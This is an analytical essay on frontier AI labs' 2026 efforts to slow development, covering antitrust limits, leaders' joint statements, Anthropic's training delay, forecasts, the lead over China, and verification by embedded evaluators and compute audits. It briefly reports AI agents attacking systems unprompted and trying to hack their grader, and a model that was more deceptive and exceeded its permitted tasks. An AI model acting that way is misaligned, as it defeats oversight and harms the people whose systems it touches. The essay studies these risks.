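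Antitrust law still allows each lab to slow down on its own, but it is less clear whether a lab may publicly offer to slow down if its rivals do. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated a company's public statement that it will raise prices if its rivals do as an invitation to collude. A lab that announced it would stop training if its competitors stopped might worry about the same accusation, but a promise to weaken safeguards if a rival does so carries no obvious antitrust risk. The law may therefore discourage conditional promises to stop, which are the more useful kind.

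Labs can avoid most of these antitrust problems by asking the government for a rule that binds them all. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors, and companies that obey a government requirement are not making an agreement with each other. Voluntary commitments that officials encourage, such as the White House accord of September 2026, carry more legal risk because official encouragement does not by itself exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act.

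Felstead recommends new legislation or clearer guidance. Congress has existing laws to build on. A law on joint research lets companies notify the government of a project to limit the damages they might owe, and a 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks. But the general guidance became less clear in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026. In its April 2026 report on distillation, Bloomberg said that uncertainty about the antitrust rules was still limiting what the labs shared.

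## The joint call to slow down in autumn 2026

The labs' safety policies let each lab respond to its rivals but don't commit the labs to slowing down together. In September 2026 the leaders of four labs, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, publicly agreed that AI development should slow. They had a decade of suspicion and litigation behind them, so their agreement is a useful test of whether people who distrust each other can cooperate on slowing down, which requires a lab to give up much more than testing a competitor's models does.

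### The months before September 12

Anthropic raised the idea in its June 4, 2026, report *When AI Builds Itself*. The report warned that within two years AI might design and train its own successors, the extreme form of recursive self-improvement. It proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

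*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from late July, has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This would make it possible to slow down later, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They turned to a government because every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Schulman, Sutskever and Shengjia Zhao, who had all left OpenAI for different competitors, still agreed on this and contributed comments.

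During the summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to. The incident, which involved Hugging Face, led OpenAI to pause some of its training in August. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. That same week, OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause, and the midterm elections were less than two months away. The lab leaders therefore had political reasons to propose limits of their own, whatever they privately thought of the danger.

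### Amodei's three steps

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, by his account, OpenAI's agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

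Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. Writing this instead of attacking OpenAI's competence probably made it easier for Altman to agree with him two and a half hours later.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. He thought that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he meant limiting how fast capabilities advance while training continues, and he proposed three steps:

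1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside inspectors, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult without government support.
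3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked the possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require safety tests before release, possibly through an international standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side with a deterrent.

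Anthropic committed only to the first step, embedded evaluators. A lab can still train at full speed with evaluators present, but they make it possible for the lab to prove that it has slowed down. It would need to prove this before rivals could safely slow down too.

### Nine hours of agreement

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded the same day. Berkowitz timed their posts at one hour, two and a half hours, and nine hours after the essay appeared. The table separates each man's general view from anything he promised on behalf of a company then or in the next few days.

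| Leader | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slowing the rate at which capabilities improve | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Hassabis | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" | Nothing specific |

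Altman went furthest of the three who responded. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. He also told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its development. In an interview released that Saturday, he said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may have cost OpenAI more than anything else said that day, but it was not a concession to Amodei, because Altman had given the interview on Friday.

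Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter while secretly setting up xAI. In 2026 he was again behind the leaders, and so was Google, where Hassabis had handed over daily control of the AI lab five weeks earlier. Limiting only the most capable models would have helped Musk's company and Google catch up, while an equal slowdown would have kept Anthropic near the front. Each man's statement therefore suited his company's interests, but this is weak evidence of insincerity because almost any slowdown would suit some of their companies.

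A stronger reason for caution is that the statements did not specify who would slow down first or by how much, so each man could mean what he said and still wait for the others. Judging whether anyone's expectations had changed requires looking at what the companies did afterward.

### What the companies did next

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. Giving up the launch was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI was applying its own standards to a faulty model, whereas pacing in Amodei's sense would also mean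 holding back models that pass.

The next day, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Earlier in the month Trump had resisted a slowdown. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

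The accord covers more of the industry than the September exchange did, because it includes Meta and Nvidia. It also lets rivals make the same promise to a government instead of relying on each other's word. But the announced deadlines are for setting up safety teams, auditors and controls, so a lab could meet them all and still train its next model as fast as before. An outside auditor may also see much less than an evaluator who works inside the lab, depending on what access the standards require.

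On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google's absence is some evidence against reading Hassabis's endorsement as company policy, though a company might support pacing and still dislike a particular text.

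Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the day it signed the Paris Call. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 on its index of AI capabilities, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) rated the two models roughly equal.

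These releases show that competition continued. They don't show that the September statements were empty, because the labs may have done most of the work on these models before then. What the labs chose to start afterward is more informative. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data showing that the company's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, had been improving much faster over the past year. He proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His proposal is closer to Amodei's second step than anything in the accord or the Paris Call, but no group of labs has adopted it.

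### What a six-week delay achieves

In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

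Rojas reported that Anthropic was moving over 100 technical employees from improving and running its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. It had restricted internal use of one frontier model until it could test the model further. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. The staff moves may matter most, because a delay helps safety only if people use the time to work on safety.

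Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given how short the labs' leads are. For a lab that is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), which suggests that investors didn't mind, though share prices move for many reasons.

A lab can fall behind its rivals without delaying dangerous AI very much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI development speeds up as AI takes over more of the research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group reported the median because the model's inputs are very uncertain, and they think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

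The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and prepare the postponed run. A delay of two to three days equals a loss of 5% to 7% of six weeks' progress. Amodei expects the smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. This is compatible with the low estimate because he was writing about Anthropic's schedule, while the forecasters were estimating when AI will reach a dangerous level of capability, and the postponed model could be weeks late without moving that date much.

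Other measures might do more. In the second essay, Amodei recommended a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate how such a wait would affect when superintelligence (ASI) arrives. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting how much of its computing power (compute) a lab may use to make AI more capable.

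| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

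A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly worse. Only the cap gives a delay close to the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judged caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination of the two to be best. A cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting period would have longer-lasting benefits.

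All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also measure only delay, and if the reassigned employees find a better way to detect deception in models, the six weeks could be worth far more than three days of extra time.

Anthropic could have stopped for longer, and distrust can partly explain why it was reluctant to. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, gave the example of a lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, however frightening the lab finds its own 20% risk. He suggested that working for Altman had left Amodei with little confidence in Altman's judgment or honesty. This is a guess about Amodei's reasoning, but it matches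 Tan's model, in which a developer has more reason to go first if it thinks it is safer than its rival.

### The lead over China

The most common objection to a slowdown is that Chinese labs would catch up. Amodei accepted part of this in his first essay, writing that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk."

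The American labs' lead limits the total delay they can create, but a partial slowdown can last longer than the lead itself. Suppose they are six months ahead and Chinese labs continue at full speed. If the American labs stop completely, they lose their lead in six months. At half speed it lasts a year, and at three-quarters speed it lasts two years. In each case they give up six months of progress. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so using up the whole lead would gain at most a year, the lower end of the year or two he wants.

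The size of the lead depends heavily on what one measures:

| Estimate | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November | American frontier companies and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Closed models and models with downloadable weights, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Best public closed models and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on general benchmarks | About 3 months |
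| Parrack, October | AI computing power in each country | About 9 to 1 |

Sebastian Raschka's estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) leaves out models that American labs have built but not released. A lab that holds back a model for safety reasons therefore makes the American lead look shorter than it is. Epoch AI's figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) covers only cyber ability, which matters a great deal for security. Neither estimate measures how well each country's labs can use AI to speed up their own research, the advantage that most worries Amodei. And if Chinese companies keep their best models private, a comparison of downloadable models could make the lead look too long.

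Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong unit for measuring a lead in AI. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it can slow down and speed up again later. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If a cap limited American labs to using 15% of their computing power for capabilities research, they would still have 1.35 units, more than China's entire supply.

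But those nine units belong to competing companies. If five labs had equal shares, each would have 0.27 units for capabilities research under the cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, an uncapped lab spends 64% of its chips on this research. If China pooled its chips in a single project and spent the same share, that project would have 0.64 units. Parrack counts both this and the possible failure of chip export controls as objections to his own argument. Rivalry among American labs could therefore reduce the time they have to be careful, even if the United States has plenty of chips.

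A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and less valuable research to steal. If each month of American delay slowed the Chinese labs by half a month, a six-month lead would allow twelve months of delay instead of six. Better security would also slow the Chinese labs, so Anthropic may recover some of the lead it loses by delaying if it makes its models harder to steal.

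Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a small lead in models would decide much. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why Amodei gives so little weight to energy, manufacturing and alliances. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

That last question exposes a difficulty in Amodei's plan. He wants a joint slowdown with both American competitors and China, but he also wants tighter chip controls, which would slow only China. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the offer of cooperation is part of an attempt to hold them back. By September 14, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* was describing China's view of pacing as a "Cold War tactic." Amodei can answer that export controls lengthen the lead and so give democracies more time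 to be careful, but the controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Still, the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### Who should set the pace

Sacks made his dare to slow down without waiting for the government the night after the first essay. He also suggested that the statements might be an "election-season psyop." Anthropic partly answered him with its delay, which no law required and which it announced four weeks after the election, too late to influence the vote. A more suspicious reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that the six weeks would end around the time the new Congress took office. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given something up, but both are still competing to release the best model.

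In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei runs the company that was winning. His summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Altman had delayed OpenAI's share sale. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks.

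Amodei's second essay goes some way toward meeting this objection. He proposed a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments whenever a lab begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- compulsory testing by government agencies or organizations they license
- embedded evaluators at every frontier lab
- a waiting period before new models can help improve their successors
- limits on models whose capabilities outrun their safety and security

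Under the proposal, the government could block a release or stop a lab from training a dangerous model or using it internally. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, according to the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These powers would bind Anthropic too, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as a request for self-regulation. But the proposal is not yet law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

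Others think Amodei asks for much too little. Lifland wants AI research and development halted as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. American labs would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

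Their disagreement comes largely from different views of how long alignment will take. If another year or two of research is enough, American labs might gain most of that time on their own. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. No plausible lead over China is that long, so he thinks an agreement with China is needed, however hard it is to get. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sees a danger in stopping and later having to restart from a weaker position. He prefers adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has settled what that would mean in practice.

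A single lab could also pause conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that halts its frontier training, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and restarts if no one else follows. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm cannot restart after stopping, which makes stopping first extremely risky. A firm that can restart loses only the time it spent paused. A company pausing alone can also define the halt in terms of its own teams and projects, without negotiating a definition with its rivals. It would still have to judge whether the others had really responded, and Irving warns that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

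Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is advancing the frontier while asking everyone to slow down. Amodei admits that a lab can still influence others from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down further and still do much of the good it hopes to do.

### Checking instead of trusting

Verification would let a lab rely on an inspector's findings instead of a rival's word. In the SAFE/UNSAFE game with a 70% risk of disaster, playing SAFE is worthwhile only if a player is at least 82% sure that the opponent will do the same. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will keep a promise to slow down, and an inspector who never makes false accusations reports no violation. If the inspector had a 78% chance of catching a violation, the clean report raises the lab's confidence from 50% to the required 82%.

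If the lab starts only 20% sure, the inspector has to catch about 94% of violations. Inspection can therefore make up for distrust, but the deeper the distrust, the more violations the inspector has to catch. At a 60% risk, even a perfect inspector would not help, because no amount of trust makes SAFE worthwhile. Only a penalty can then change the lab's choice, which is Karpf's point about bank supervisors.

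Embedded evaluators could settle some questions that outsiders now argue about. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had slowed down or had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. An evaluator with access to the schedule and the chips could check whether Anthropic had planned a November run and what its computers were doing instead. But the answer can change rivals' behavior only if they learn it, so evaluators who report only to the company that invited them may make that company safer without reassuring anyone else.

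Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that inspectors also need to track computing power. Labs would regularly report how much they use for capabilities research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on this, because a lab could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored machines. For example, if a lab kept capabilities research to a 15% cap on the 90% of its chips that auditors can see, but used the other 10% entirely for that research, it would be using 23.5% of its total computing power on capabilities research.

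Pachocki proposed limits on the models themselves, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as the model improves. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea as one part of a wider system but point out that labs could game it. For example, a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. Pachocki noted that scores are hard to compare between labs and that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining.

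Inspection is harder across borders. American labs can give METR's staff badges and laptops, but the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to give each other's inspectors the same access. An international agreement would probably have to rely more on tracking chips and monitoring large data centers, which would reveal less about what each lab was doing.

Even perfect evaluators could address only some kinds of distrust. They can check whether a lab tests its models properly, protects them from theft and keeps to a limit on how fast it develops AI, so they can help with doubts about its competence or its promises. They might also check who is allowed to give a powerful model orders. But they cannot establish what Altman, Musk or Amodei would do with a safe and obedient AGI. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever worried that Musk would keep control after promising to give it up, and an evaluator's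 report on the lab's safety work would not have reassured them.
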